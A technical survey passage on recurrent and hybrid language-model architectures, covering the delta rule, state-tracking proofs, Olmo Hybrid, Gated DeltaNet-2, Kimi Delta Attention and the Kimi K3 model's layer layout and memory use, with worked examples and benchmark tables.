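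The first version of the hybrid found the hidden sentence at 4,096 tokens only 36% of the time. Adding one normalization step, which rescales the numbers inside a layer, raised that to 100% but cut the FDA score from 65.9 to 52.4. An interleaved Mamba-2 scored 71.0 on FDA, higher than either. Lahoti and colleagues call the behaviour of such mixtures "complex and oftentimes unintuitive", and their results do not establish which recurrent layer works best with attention.

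### RWKV-7 and xLSTM 7B

Two other lines of recurrent language models do without attention. One is RWKV, which comes from an open-source project under the Linux Foundation. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its seventh generation. According to Fujii and Yamakita, the transition in RWKV-7 combines a separate decay for each entry of the state with an input-dependent term that mixes entries. They had to add a term of this kind to Mamba-3 for it to track rearrangements.

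xLSTM, the revised LSTM with matrix-shaped cells, has reached 7 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the largest Mamba-3 in the March 2026 tests. *xLSTM 7B* (2025) reports that the model performs comparably to other language models of its size and generates text faster and more efficiently than models based on Llama or Mamba. The comparison predates Mamba-3, and the speed claim comes from the model's own developers.

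Increasing model size alone has not solved the retrieval problem. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Roger Waleffe and co-workers trained Mamba, Mamba-2 and transformer models, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same data. With an input of only about 1,000 tokens, both Mamba models were significantly worse than the transformer at looking up a number in a phone book. Much larger models with recurrent layers, up to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, still use some attention.

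## Olmo Hybrid: a controlled test of recurrence mixed with attention

Several companies have released hybrid models, but they trained them on different data and for different lengths of time, so comparing them reveals little about architecture. The Allen Institute for AI could run a more controlled comparison because it had already published a 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3 7B, along with its training recipe. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of that model's attention layers with recurrent ones, changed little else and trained the result on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. They attribute this to better state tracking, but some of their own experiments are evidence against that explanation.

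### The delta rule

The recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid is Gated DeltaNet, which grew out of linear attention. In symbols, linear attention's running total of key-value products is a matrix S:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

A lookup with a query q returns Sᵀq. The layer never removes anything from S, so if a text first gives Alice's total as 3 coins and later as 7, a lookup under "Alice" returns their sum, 10.

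The delta rule avoids this by reading before it writes:

1. Read the value now stored under the new key: r_t = S_{t−1}ᵀ k_t.
2. Subtract it from the new value: v_t − r_t.
3. Write the difference under the key, scaled by a gate β_t between 0 and 1: S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − r_t)ᵀ.

The layer scales every key to length 1, so a lookup under the same key straight afterwards returns (1 − β_t) r_t + β_t v_t. A gate of 1 replaces the old value, and a gate of 0 leaves it alone. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay α_t, which fades the whole memory at once. With the terms collected, and I for the identity matrix, the update is

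S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

In the example below, Alice's key is (1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 1). In the text, Alice gets 3 coins, then Bob gets 5, then Alice gets 7. The delta gate is 1 throughout, and the decay, where there is one, is 0.9.

| Update rule | Lookup for Alice | Lookup for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 10 | 5 |
| Decay, then add (as in Mamba-2) | 9.43 | 4.5 |
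| Delta rule | 7 | 5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 7 | 4.5 |

Decay alone does not solve the problem, because most of Alice's old value remains when the new one arrives. Decay also fades Bob's value, which nobody changed.

The correction is exact only when keys are at right angles. Suppose Bob's key were (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with Alice's. After storing 3 for Alice and then 5 for Bob, the delta rule returns 5 for Bob but 4.92 instead of 3 for Alice, because writing Bob's value also changed hers. Linear attention would return 6.8 for Bob and 6 for Alice, so the delta rule is still closer on both. Keys in Olmo Hybrid have 96 numbers, so each head can hold at most 96 keys that don't interfere with each other.

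The update is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the stored value and the new one, with β_t as the learning rate. S can therefore be seen as a set of weights that the network adjusts as it processes its input, while its ordinary weights stay fixed after training. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber made this connection in 2021, when they described linear transformers as "fast weight programmers".

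### Tracking shuffled objects

Formally, each input in a state-tracking problem is an operation on the state, such as "swap cups 1 and 3", and the answer is the result of applying all the operations in order. With a light switch, the operations are "flip" and "do nothing", and the problem is parity. Tracking shuffles of five items is harder, and a standard Mamba-3 does it poorly.

Gated DeltaNet can perform a swap if it is allowed to subtract up to twice what it reads. Suppose the state is (1, 0), meaning that the ball is under cup 1 of two, and the key is (1, −1)/√2. Reading the state with this key and subtracting the result once gives (0.5, 0.5), which no longer shows where the ball is. Subtracting it twice gives (0, 1), which means the ball is under cup 2. Grazzi and co-workers proposed this doubling, called the negative-eigenvalue extension, and Olmo Hybrid uses it. The doubled subtraction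 is a reflection, the same kind of operation that Fujii and Yamakita added to Mamba-3.

Circuit theory offers an answer to whether other architectures can do this. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, provided the number of gates grows only polynomially. The class NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking shuffles of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. So if the two classes differ, no fixed-depth transformer can track such shuffles over sequences of every length. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

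Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that this limit also applies to S4 and Mamba, even though state space models carry a state. Each entry of Mamba's state has its own decay, so the weight on each past input is a product of ordinary numbers, and TC⁰ circuits can multiply a long list of numbers. The proof assumes that each number in the model has a bit length proportional to the logarithm of the input length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) reaches the same conclusion with much longer numbers. The argument fails when the transition is a full matrix that changes with the input, because TC⁰ circuits are thought to be unable to multiply a long list of such matrices.

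In 2024, Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on three problems with 60 possible states each to find the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network and a version of S4 with an input-dependent matrix needed one layer at every sequence length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, except on addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. One of the other two problems lies within TC⁰, so the proof does not rule out a fixed-depth solution there, and either these architectures cannot express one or training did not find it.

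### Combining tracking with recall

Gated DeltaNet has the opposite weakness, since its fixed-size state cannot hold a long list. Merrill and colleagues devised a task for Olmo Hybrid that needs both abilities. A short program stores a list of bits, sets five variables to positions in the list, swaps the variables many times and then returns the bit at the position one of them now holds. They prove that a hybrid can solve this by switching layer type once, in either order. It can track the swaps and then look up the bit, or look up all five bits and then track the swaps.

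Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts. The hybrid stayed essentially perfect on the combined task at every length, while the transformer and the pure Gated DeltaNet got worse as length increased. Without the negative-eigenvalue extension, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at 128 swaps, where guessing would score 50%.

Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, gets a similar separation without the unproven conjecture. In his task, the model reads a string of bits and then a position, and reports the bit at that position, flipped if the string contains an odd number of 1s. For the string 1011 and position 2, the bit is 0 and there are three 1s, so the answer is 1. A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer without a scratchpad. Attention alone cannot, because fixed-depth transformers whose numbers have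 a fixed number of bits fall within a class of circuits that provably cannot compute parity. Gated DeltaNet alone needs a state of at least n − 1 bits for a string of n bits, because the answers for all n positions together almost determine the string.

| Model | What the proofs establish | Unproven assumption | Precision of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of fixed depth | cannot track shuffles of five objects at every length | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | grows with the logarithm of the input |
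| S4 and Mamba | the same | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | grows with the logarithm of the input |
| Gated DeltaNet with the extension | can track the shuffles, but cannot recall from a list much larger than its state | none | grows with the logarithm of the input |
| Hybrid of the two | can track, recall and combine them | none | grows with the logarithm of the input |
| Attention only, without a long chain of thought | cannot combine parity with retrieval | none | fixed |

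The fixed precision in the last row limits Steifer's result, because he notes that transformers with other number formats and position codes can compute parity. The result doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, but it depends on how the model rounds, and it concerns parity, a much easier problem than shuffles.

### Writing the state down instead

A transformer can compensate by writing out each intermediate state and reading it back in. Each written token passes through all the layers, so depth limits only how much the model can compute between one token and the next. Steifer cites earlier proofs that a transformer with a polynomial-length chain of thought can simulate broad classes of computation.

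Each token in the chain requires a full pass through the model, and the passes have to run one after another. At five tokens per arrangement, 1,000 swaps take 5,000 tokens, which would add about 1.6 gigabytes to the key-value cache by Singh's figures for Llama-3-70B. A recurrent layer does the same tracking as it reads the input, without generating any tokens.

Steifer proves that, on his task, a model with attention alone needs a chain of thought that grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the input length. That power is 1/(d − 1), where d is the depth of a circuit equivalent to the model. For d = 10 and an input of a million tokens, the bound is about 5 tokens, ignoring a constant that the proof leaves unspecified, and it is smaller for deeper models. The theorem therefore shows that the chain of thought must grow with the input but gives little idea of how long it must be in a real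 model.

Writing out a chain of thought doesn't help a pure Gated DeltaNet or other recurrent networks with recall. A chain of thought does have the advantage over hidden recurrence that people can read it, and a later section discusses what that means for oversight.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Olmo Hybrid repeats a pattern of three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and one layer with attention over the whole text. Olmo 3, the comparison model, also has full attention in only a quarter of its layers. In the rest, a token can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. So the experiment compares recurrence with short-range attention. Each Gated DeltaNet layer holds about 1 megabyte of state, against 16 for a short-range attention layer.

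Merrill and colleagues removed two of the 32 heads to keep the model's size and training speed close to those of Olmo 3, which left the hybrid with 7.0 billion parameters against Olmo 3's 6.8 billion. The hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to reach Olmo 3's loss on ordinary web text and 49% fewer to match it on MMLU. The table shows scores after pretraining, the main training run, and after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. Higher scores are better.

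| Test | Olmo 3, pretraining | Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
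| LBPP (coding) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

After pretraining, the hybrid was worse at code and general questions. Mid-training removed those deficits, and the hybrid was then ahead in all five broad categories and level on the last two tests. The code results fit poorly with the theory, because code is its main example of a task that needs tracking and recall together.

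The two runs also differed in ways unrelated to recurrence. The hybrid trained on an improved data mix that the institute had prepared for its larger Olmo 3 32B, and it used a different learning-rate schedule. Its mid-training used filtered data and twice the batch size. Merrill and colleagues report that early trials with the original data mix showed similar trends, but those trials covered only the start of training. The 49% is therefore an estimate of the combined effect of the architecture and these other changes.

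On RULER, a set of retrieval tasks in long texts, the hybrid scored below Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens (92.8 against 95.8) and above it at 64,000 (76.9 against 70.9). The released version scores 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, but it also drops the position codes from its attention layers, a change that Merrill and colleagues do not report trying on Olmo 3. They also tested Falcon Mamba, a model of similar size with no attention, trained by another group on about as many tokens. It scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens and 0 at 64,000.

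The hybrid's advantage shrank when Merrill and colleagues trained the model as an assistant. After they trained both models on long written reasoning, the hybrid still led on knowledge, with 80.5 against 74.9 on MMLU, but fell slightly behind on competition mathematics, with 66.2 against 69.6 on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for school students. After further training to answer directly and match people's preferences, it fell much further behind on the same contest, with 10.1 against 23.5. They suspect the training recipe is the cause, since the institute had designed it for Olmo 3. Even so, these scores provide no evidence that built-in state tracking helps a model that can also reason in writing.

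Rounding errors also sharply lowered the hybrid's scores under the usual software settings for speed, probably because the errors build up as the layer updates its state thousands of times. Storing the state in 32-bit numbers largely fixed this. The settings that avoided the problem initially cut generation speed to between about half and nine-tenths of Olmo 3's, though later software work recovered much of the loss. The team has not yet checked whether the hybrid behaves differently on safety tests.

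### Scaling studies

To isolate the architecture, Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet and the 3:1 hybrid on identical data, with the same settings, at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured each one after five different amounts of training and fitted a standard formula for the loss:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The coefficient B measures how much data the architecture needs, so lower is better. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The differences in E and A were too small to be conclusive.

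A 12% lower B means a much larger saving in tokens because the exponent is small. If the other terms are equal, the hybrid needs (83.7 / 94.9)^(1/0.22) of the transformer's tokens, or about 57%. Using a more flexible fit, Merrill and colleagues project that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters, 1.68 times at 7 billion and 1.89 times at 70 billion.

The last of these numbers should be read with caution. The fit predicted the loss of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%, which is impressive for models seven times larger than any in the study. But its prediction for Olmo 3 32B was off by 0.03, which is as large as the difference in loss between Olmo 3 7B (2.17) and the hybrid (2.14).

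### Does state tracking explain the gain?

Merrill and colleagues use a model of learning from Eric Michaud and co-workers to explain why the ability to track shuffled cups should matter for MMLU, where few questions involve such a task. The model treats language as a very large number of separate skills, some common and most rare, and a network learns each one after seeing enough examples. Merrill and colleagues add that any given architecture cannot express some of the skills exactly and has to approximate them with something like a lookup table, which takes more examples. A more expressive architecture has to approximate fewer skills, so it needs less data overall.

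In the version that best fits their measurements, B is proportional to

(1 − ε) T^b + ε T′^b

where ε is the share of skills that the architecture cannot express, T is the number of examples that an expressible skill needs and T′ the number that an inexpressible one needs. The measured gap in B then says how many skills would have to be involved. Suppose that the hybrid can express everything and that an inexpressible skill takes ten times as many examples. About 20% of all skills would have to lie beyond the transformer. If it takes a hundred times as many, the share is about 8%. Either is a lot of language to depend on the difference between TC⁰ and NC¹.

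Their own comparisons give a more direct test. They measured how many bits each billion-parameter model needed per byte of benchmark text, where lower is better. The transformer scored 0.682, the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet 0.669 and a hybrid with Mamba-2, which is confined to TC⁰, 0.698. These scores fit the theory, but the hybrid without the negative-eigenvalue extension scored 0.667, as good as the version with it, even though removing the extension had ruined the small models' ability to track swaps. The pure Gated DeltaNet models showed the same pattern.

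Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. They leave open whether Gated DeltaNet without the extension can still do some things that transformers cannot. Steifer's construction gives some reason to think it can, since it computes parity without the extension, provided the input gives each bit twice. Merrill and colleagues also report that the hybrid's training was steadier, with fewer sudden jumps in gradient size, which might explain part of the gain. The saving in data is well supported at small scale and plausible at 7 billion parameters, but the evidence that state tracking causes it is weak.

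### Separate gates for erasing and writing

Another candidate is the quality of the memory. Mamba-2 can only fade its old state, while Gated DeltaNet can replace a particular entry. If this is what matters, a better way of editing the memory should bring further gains, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) reports that it does.

Their target is the gate β, which decides both how much of the old value to erase and how much of the new one to write. When Alice's entry holds 3 and the new value is 7, a gate between 0 and 1 can produce anything from 3 to 7. It cannot keep both and store 10, or clear the entry and write nothing. The network can partly work around this by changing the value it writes, but the gate is also a single number for the whole head, so every part of the key and value gets the same treatment. Gated DeltaNet-2 uses two lists of gates:

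S_t = (I − k_t (b_t ⊙ k_t)ᵀ) D_t S_{t−1} + k_t (w_t ⊙ v_t)ᵀ

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The erase gates b_t have one number for each entry of the key, and the write gates w_t have one for each entry of the value. D_t applies a separate decay to each key entry, an idea from Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in the Kimi models. When all the erase and write gates have the same value, the formula becomes Kimi Delta Attention.

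Hatamizadeh and colleagues work at Nvidia, and two of the three also developed the original Gated DeltaNet. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, using the same recipe for every design. Without any attention, the new layer averaged 53.1% on language and common-sense tests, against 52.1% for the original. The gain was larger when the model had to find one of several similar facts in 4,096 tokens of filler, where the new layer scored 37.8%, the original 27.8% and a transformer 38.2%. The one clear reversal was on a test with a value that is hard to compress, where the original scored 60.6% at 4,096 tokens and the new layer 31.8%. On extraction and question answering from real documents, the new layer averaged 29.9%, far below the transformer's 38.1%.

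When Hatamizadeh and colleagues kept the gates but stopped subtracting the old value, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 15.90 to 16.28, while the score on the similar-facts test fell from 37.8% to 30.9%. Reading the old value before writing therefore matters most where entries compete for space. Letting the erase gate go up to 2, which allows swaps, gave no consistent gain. This agrees with the Olmo ablations and is further evidence that the gains on ordinary benchmarks don't come from the ability to track shuffles.

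They also trained larger hybrids, with 31.6 billion parameters of which 3.2 billion are active for any one token. Each kept a few layers of full attention, and only the recurrent layer differed between them. Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 62.7% over tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense, compared with 61.3% for Kimi Delta Attention and 60.1% for Mamba-2. The widest gap was in mathematics, where the three scored 72.3%, 69.5% and 66.3% respectively.

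## Kimi K3: recurrence in a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

In October 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi Delta Attention, one of the layers that Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared with their own, along with a 48-billion-parameter test model. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses Kimi Delta Attention in about three-quarters of its layers. K3 shows that a model close to the best available can rely heavily on recurrent layers. It is harder to establish how much those layers contribute to its quality, because Moonshot's matched comparison with full attention used the much smaller test model.

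### A separate forgetting rate for each channel

Gated DeltaNet multiplies its whole memory matrix S by a single decay at each token, so everything in one head fades at the same speed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, replaced that single number with a list:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) D_t S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The key k_t, value v_t and write gate β_t are as in Gated DeltaNet. D_t is a diagonal matrix of 128 decays between 0 and 1, one for each row of S. Each row corresponds to one of the 128 numbers in a key, which Zhang and colleagues call channels. The layer computes new decays from each token.

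If one row has a constant decay of 0.5 and another has 0.9999, the first keeps 0.1% of its content after ten tokens, while the second keeps 90% after a thousand. A Gated DeltaNet head with a decay of 0.99 loses half the content of every row in 69 tokens. *Super Apriel* (2026), a paper on another model that uses the layer, describes the purpose of separate decays as letting some parts of the state hold facts for a long time while others refresh working memory.

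With 128 separate decay rates, it matters whether the layer fades the state before or after removing the old value. Suppose a state has two rows that hold 5 and 1, with decays of 0.5 and 1, and the layer writes a new value of 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8) with a write gate of 1. Kimi Delta Attention fades the state first, to 2.5 and 1. It then reads 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.3 under the new key and adds the missing 7.7 along that key, so the rows become 7.12 and 7.16. A lookup with the same key then returns exactly 10. If the layer removed the old value before fading the state, the lookup would return 9.18. In Gated DeltaNet the order makes no difference, because one decay scales every row equally.

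K3 uses a modified version in which each decay has a floor of e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter article that works through Moonshot's technical report and code. A row can lose nearly all its content in one token but never all of it. The floor helps the software process 16 tokens together, which reduces a million sequential updates to 62,500 without changing the result. This faster method divides by accumulated decays, which without a floor can come so close to zero that the division fails. Sixteen decays at the floor multiply to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, which the processors' number formats can still represent.

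Separate decays seem to help. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to reverse a string, look up values by key and keep track of 64 stacks of items. Kimi Delta Attention had the highest accuracy at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, while Mamba-2, which has no delta rule, failed all three tasks. These are accuracies on the training task in very small networks, and a different developer provides better evidence. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

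### The Kimi Linear experiment

To test the layer at a useful size, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with the same number of parameters and training recipe. The first had full attention in every layer, using the compressed cache from DeepSeek-V2. The second replaced three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, and the third, Kimi Linear, replaced them with Kimi Delta Attention.

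All three are mixture-of-experts models. Each of their large feed-forward layers contains 256 sub-networks, called experts, and runs only 8 of them for any one token, so 3 billion of the 48 billion parameters are active at a time. Each model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The table shows selected scores, and higher is better. Rows marked "instructed" give scores after a second stage of training on instructions and worked answers. The long-text average covers eight scores on inputs of about 128,000 tokens.

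| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (code) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science), instructed | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), instructed | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
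| LiveBench (mixed tasks), instructed | 45.7 | 46.4 | 45.2 |
| EvalPlus, instructed | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| Long-text average | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear did best overall, with clear leads in knowledge and science and small ones in mathematics. The paper's summary claims a lead over full attention "across all evaluated tasks", but in its tables full attention did better on LiveBench and EvalPlus after instruction training and on three of the eight long-text scores.

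Kimi Linear's lead on long texts depended on both its new recurrent layer and the removal of position codes from its attention layers. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid, which is also recurrent, scored a point below full attention on long texts. Zhang and colleagues left out the position codes because they reasoned that the recurrent layers already register order, since older content has faded more. A version of Kimi Linear with position codes averaged 51.8, slightly below full attention.

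The 3:1 ratio of recurrent to attention layers comes from trials on a model with 653 million active parameters. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.77 with attention everywhere, 5.66 with one recurrent layer per attention layer, 5.65 with three, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen, which is worse than the pure transformer. One and three gave almost the same quality, so the reason to choose three is that it needs less compute.

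In a scaling study of five model sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, full attention needed about 1.16 times as much computation as Kimi Linear to reach the same loss. This may understate the difference, because the team tuned the settings for full attention and reused them for Kimi Linear. But the fitted loss for full attention falls slightly faster as computation grows, so the fit gives no reason to expect the advantage to widen in larger models. Merrill and colleagues projected a widening advantage for Olmo Hybrid, using a different formula and a different kind of model.

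The two projects also got different results from later training. Olmo Hybrid lost its lead in competition mathematics once the models learned to reason in writing. Zhang and colleagues trained Kimi Linear and the full-attention model further by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, and Kimi Linear improved faster on the training problems and on two tests. The difference may come from the training recipes, since Moonshot used its own and Olmo Hybrid reused one made for a transformer.

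The memory and time saved grow with the length of the text. Three of every four layers no longer add to the key-value cache, so the cache shrinks by up to 75%. Reading 4,000 to 16,000 tokens took about as long as with full attention, but reading a million was 2.9 times faster. At a million tokens, writing was up to 6.3 times faster, taking 1.84 milliseconds per token instead of 11.48. The 6.3-fold speedup depends on serving several texts together, which the smaller cache makes possible. With one text at a time, writing was about 2.2 times faster.

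### Kimi K3's size, standing and hardware

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that comes with the weights, the company gives the following figures:

| Property | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | 104 billion |
| Layers | 93 |
| Layers with Kimi Delta Attention | 69 |
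| Layers with full attention (compressed cache) | 24 |
| Maximum input | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Experts per layer | 896, of which 16 run for each token |

Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, had about 1 trillion parameters and full attention in all 61 layers, according to LMSYS (2026), which works on software for serving language models. Moonshot says K3 uses computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as the earlier Kimi K2. That figure combines the effects of the recurrent layers, sparser use of experts, a new way of passing information between layers, and better data and training recipes. The Kimi Linear study measured a gain of only 1.16 times, which suggests that most of K3's improvement came from changes other than the recurrent layers.

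Independent testers placed K3 near the top at its launch. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 57.1 on version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, fourth among 580 models, codepointer reports. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9 and Claude Opus 4.8 55.7. The next-highest open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. The newsletter genaiassembling reports in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* that K3 led WebDev Arena, a blind comparison of models' coding, within hours of its launch. Moonshot AI concedes in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and offers a noticeably worse user experience.

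On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, Moonshot reports scores of 74.7 for K3, 74.3 for GPT-5.5, 73.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Fable 5. Recurrence in 69 layers has therefore not obviously damaged K3's use of long inputs, although a score for the whole model cannot separate the effect of the recurrent layers from that of the attention layers.

Running K3 takes a data center or something close to one. Its weights use about 4 bits each, or roughly 1.4 terabytes in total. Eighteen Nvidia H100 processors, with 80 gigabytes each, could hold them with almost no room for anything else. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators linked by fast connections, because the experts for successive tokens sit on different processors. Recurrence does not reduce these hardware requirements.

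The recurrent state also complicates serving. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, a server can save the computation for that shared beginning and reuse it. With a key-value cache this is simple, because each token has its own entry and the server can cut the cache off at any point. A recurrent state has no separate entries for each token, so once the model has read token 5,000, the server cannot recover the state at token 4,900 unless it saved a copy at that point. Moonshot says this posed new problems for existing software, and it contributed an implementation for K3 to vLLM.

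### Memory at a million tokens

Each head in a Kimi Delta Attention layer keeps a 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers. A plain attention head with keys and values of length 128 stores 256 numbers per token, so it reaches 16,384 after 64 tokens. At a million tokens it stores 256 million numbers, over 15,000 times as many as the recurrent head, whose matrix stays the same size.

That comparison exaggerates how much memory recurrence saves in K3, because Moonshot's alternative was an attention layer with a compressed cache. Codepointer calculates the sizes from K3's published settings, at 2 bytes per number. A plain attention layer with K3's 96 heads would store 49,152 bytes per token. The compressed version stores one shared list of 576 numbers per token, or 1,152 bytes, and rebuilds each head's keys and values from it. A recurrent layer takes about 3.4 megabytes in total, including a small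 store for the convolutions that blend neighbouring tokens. The 69 recurrent layers together take about 232 megabytes.

The table applies these figures to one user's text, for K3 and two hypothetical versions that have attention in all 93 layers.

| Tokens read | Plain attention, 93 layers | Compressed attention, 93 layers | K3: 69 recurrent, 24 compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 GB | 0.11 GB | 0.26 GB |
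| 10,000 | 46 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.51 GB |
| 100,000 | 457 GB | 10.7 GB | 3.0 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 4,571 GB | 107 GB | 27.9 GB |

At a million tokens, compression cuts cache memory by a factor of 43, and recurrence cuts what remains by a factor of 3.8. K3 therefore needs about a twelfth as much cache memory as Llama-3-70B for the same text, although it has 40 times as many parameters.

Recurrence cannot save much more than this in K3, because the 24 attention layers still add 27,648 bytes per token and account for 99% of the total at a million tokens. However long the text, the saving can't exceed a factor of 93/24, or about 3.9. Below roughly 2,900 tokens, K3 uses more memory than a version with compressed attention in every layer would, because its recurrent layers take up their full 232 megabytes from the first token of each request. Some software also stores the recurrent matrices in 32-bit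 numbers, which nearly doubles this fixed amount.

### Why K3 keeps 24 attention layers

Moonshot could have removed the growing cache completely by using recurrence in all 93 layers. Zhang and colleagues justify keeping some attention by calling retrieval from long texts the main bottleneck for purely linear models. The state's fixed size limits retrieval, as it does in Mamba-3, and a head with 128-number keys can store at most 128 keys without interference between them. Codepointer gives the same explanation for K3, whose attention layers can retrieve an exact token from far back in the text.

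SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists the attention layers as layers 4, 8 and so on up to 92, plus layer 93. Every group of three recurrent layers therefore feeds a layer that can search the whole text, and the final layer can do so too. None of the 24 attention layers uses position codes, so K3 depends on its recurrent layers for word order, as Kimi Linear did.

Moonshot kept this layout in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November 2026. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that all 69 recurrent layers remain and that the main change is in the other 24, the attention layers. In K3, these compare each query with the entire preceding text. In K3.1 Pro, they use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small learned component selects up to 2,048 positions and full attention runs only over those, or about 0.2% of the positions in a million-token text.

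Tokens are selected separately for each query, so the server has to keep the ones a query skips in case a later query needs them. Sparse attention therefore saves reading and computation, while the recurrent layers save storage. The change also suggests that, even after three-quarters of the layers had stopped searching past tokens, Moonshot found the search in the remaining quarter demanding enough to redesign.

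### Arguments for returning to full attention

MiniMax, a company in Shanghai, tried a large hybrid before Moonshot did and then gave it up. Its MiniMax-Text-01, from January 2025, has 456 billion parameters and seven layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. MiniMax M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention throughout. Haohai Sun, who led pretraining at the company, explained the change in a post titled *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

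Sun writes that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning that combines several facts. He argues more broadly that the weaknesses of more efficient attention may show up only in abilities that nobody is measuring yet, and that finding them requires expensive experiments on large models. He adds that software for linear and sparse attention was less mature, which reduced the savings in practice. He still expected these methods to become worthwhile as texts grow longer and processors improve more slowly.

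The warning about benchmarks also applies to Kimi Linear, since much of its evidence consists of scores on familiar tests. The failure itself may not carry over, because the designs differ. MiniMax-Text-01 used lightning attention, a linear recurrence whose decay is fixed in advance and which never corrects an old entry. Kimi Delta Attention makes the decay depend on the input and subtracts the old value before writing a new one. MiniMax also used full attention in one layer of eight, a ratio at which Moonshot's small trial found a slight loss in quality.

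*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) raises a different doubt, about whether the recurrent layers in a hybrid remember much at all. This controlled study compared seven designs. One used full attention in every layer, and the other six replaced it in every second layer with a mechanism that needs less computation. Three of the six used sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and three used a recurrence (lightning attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet).

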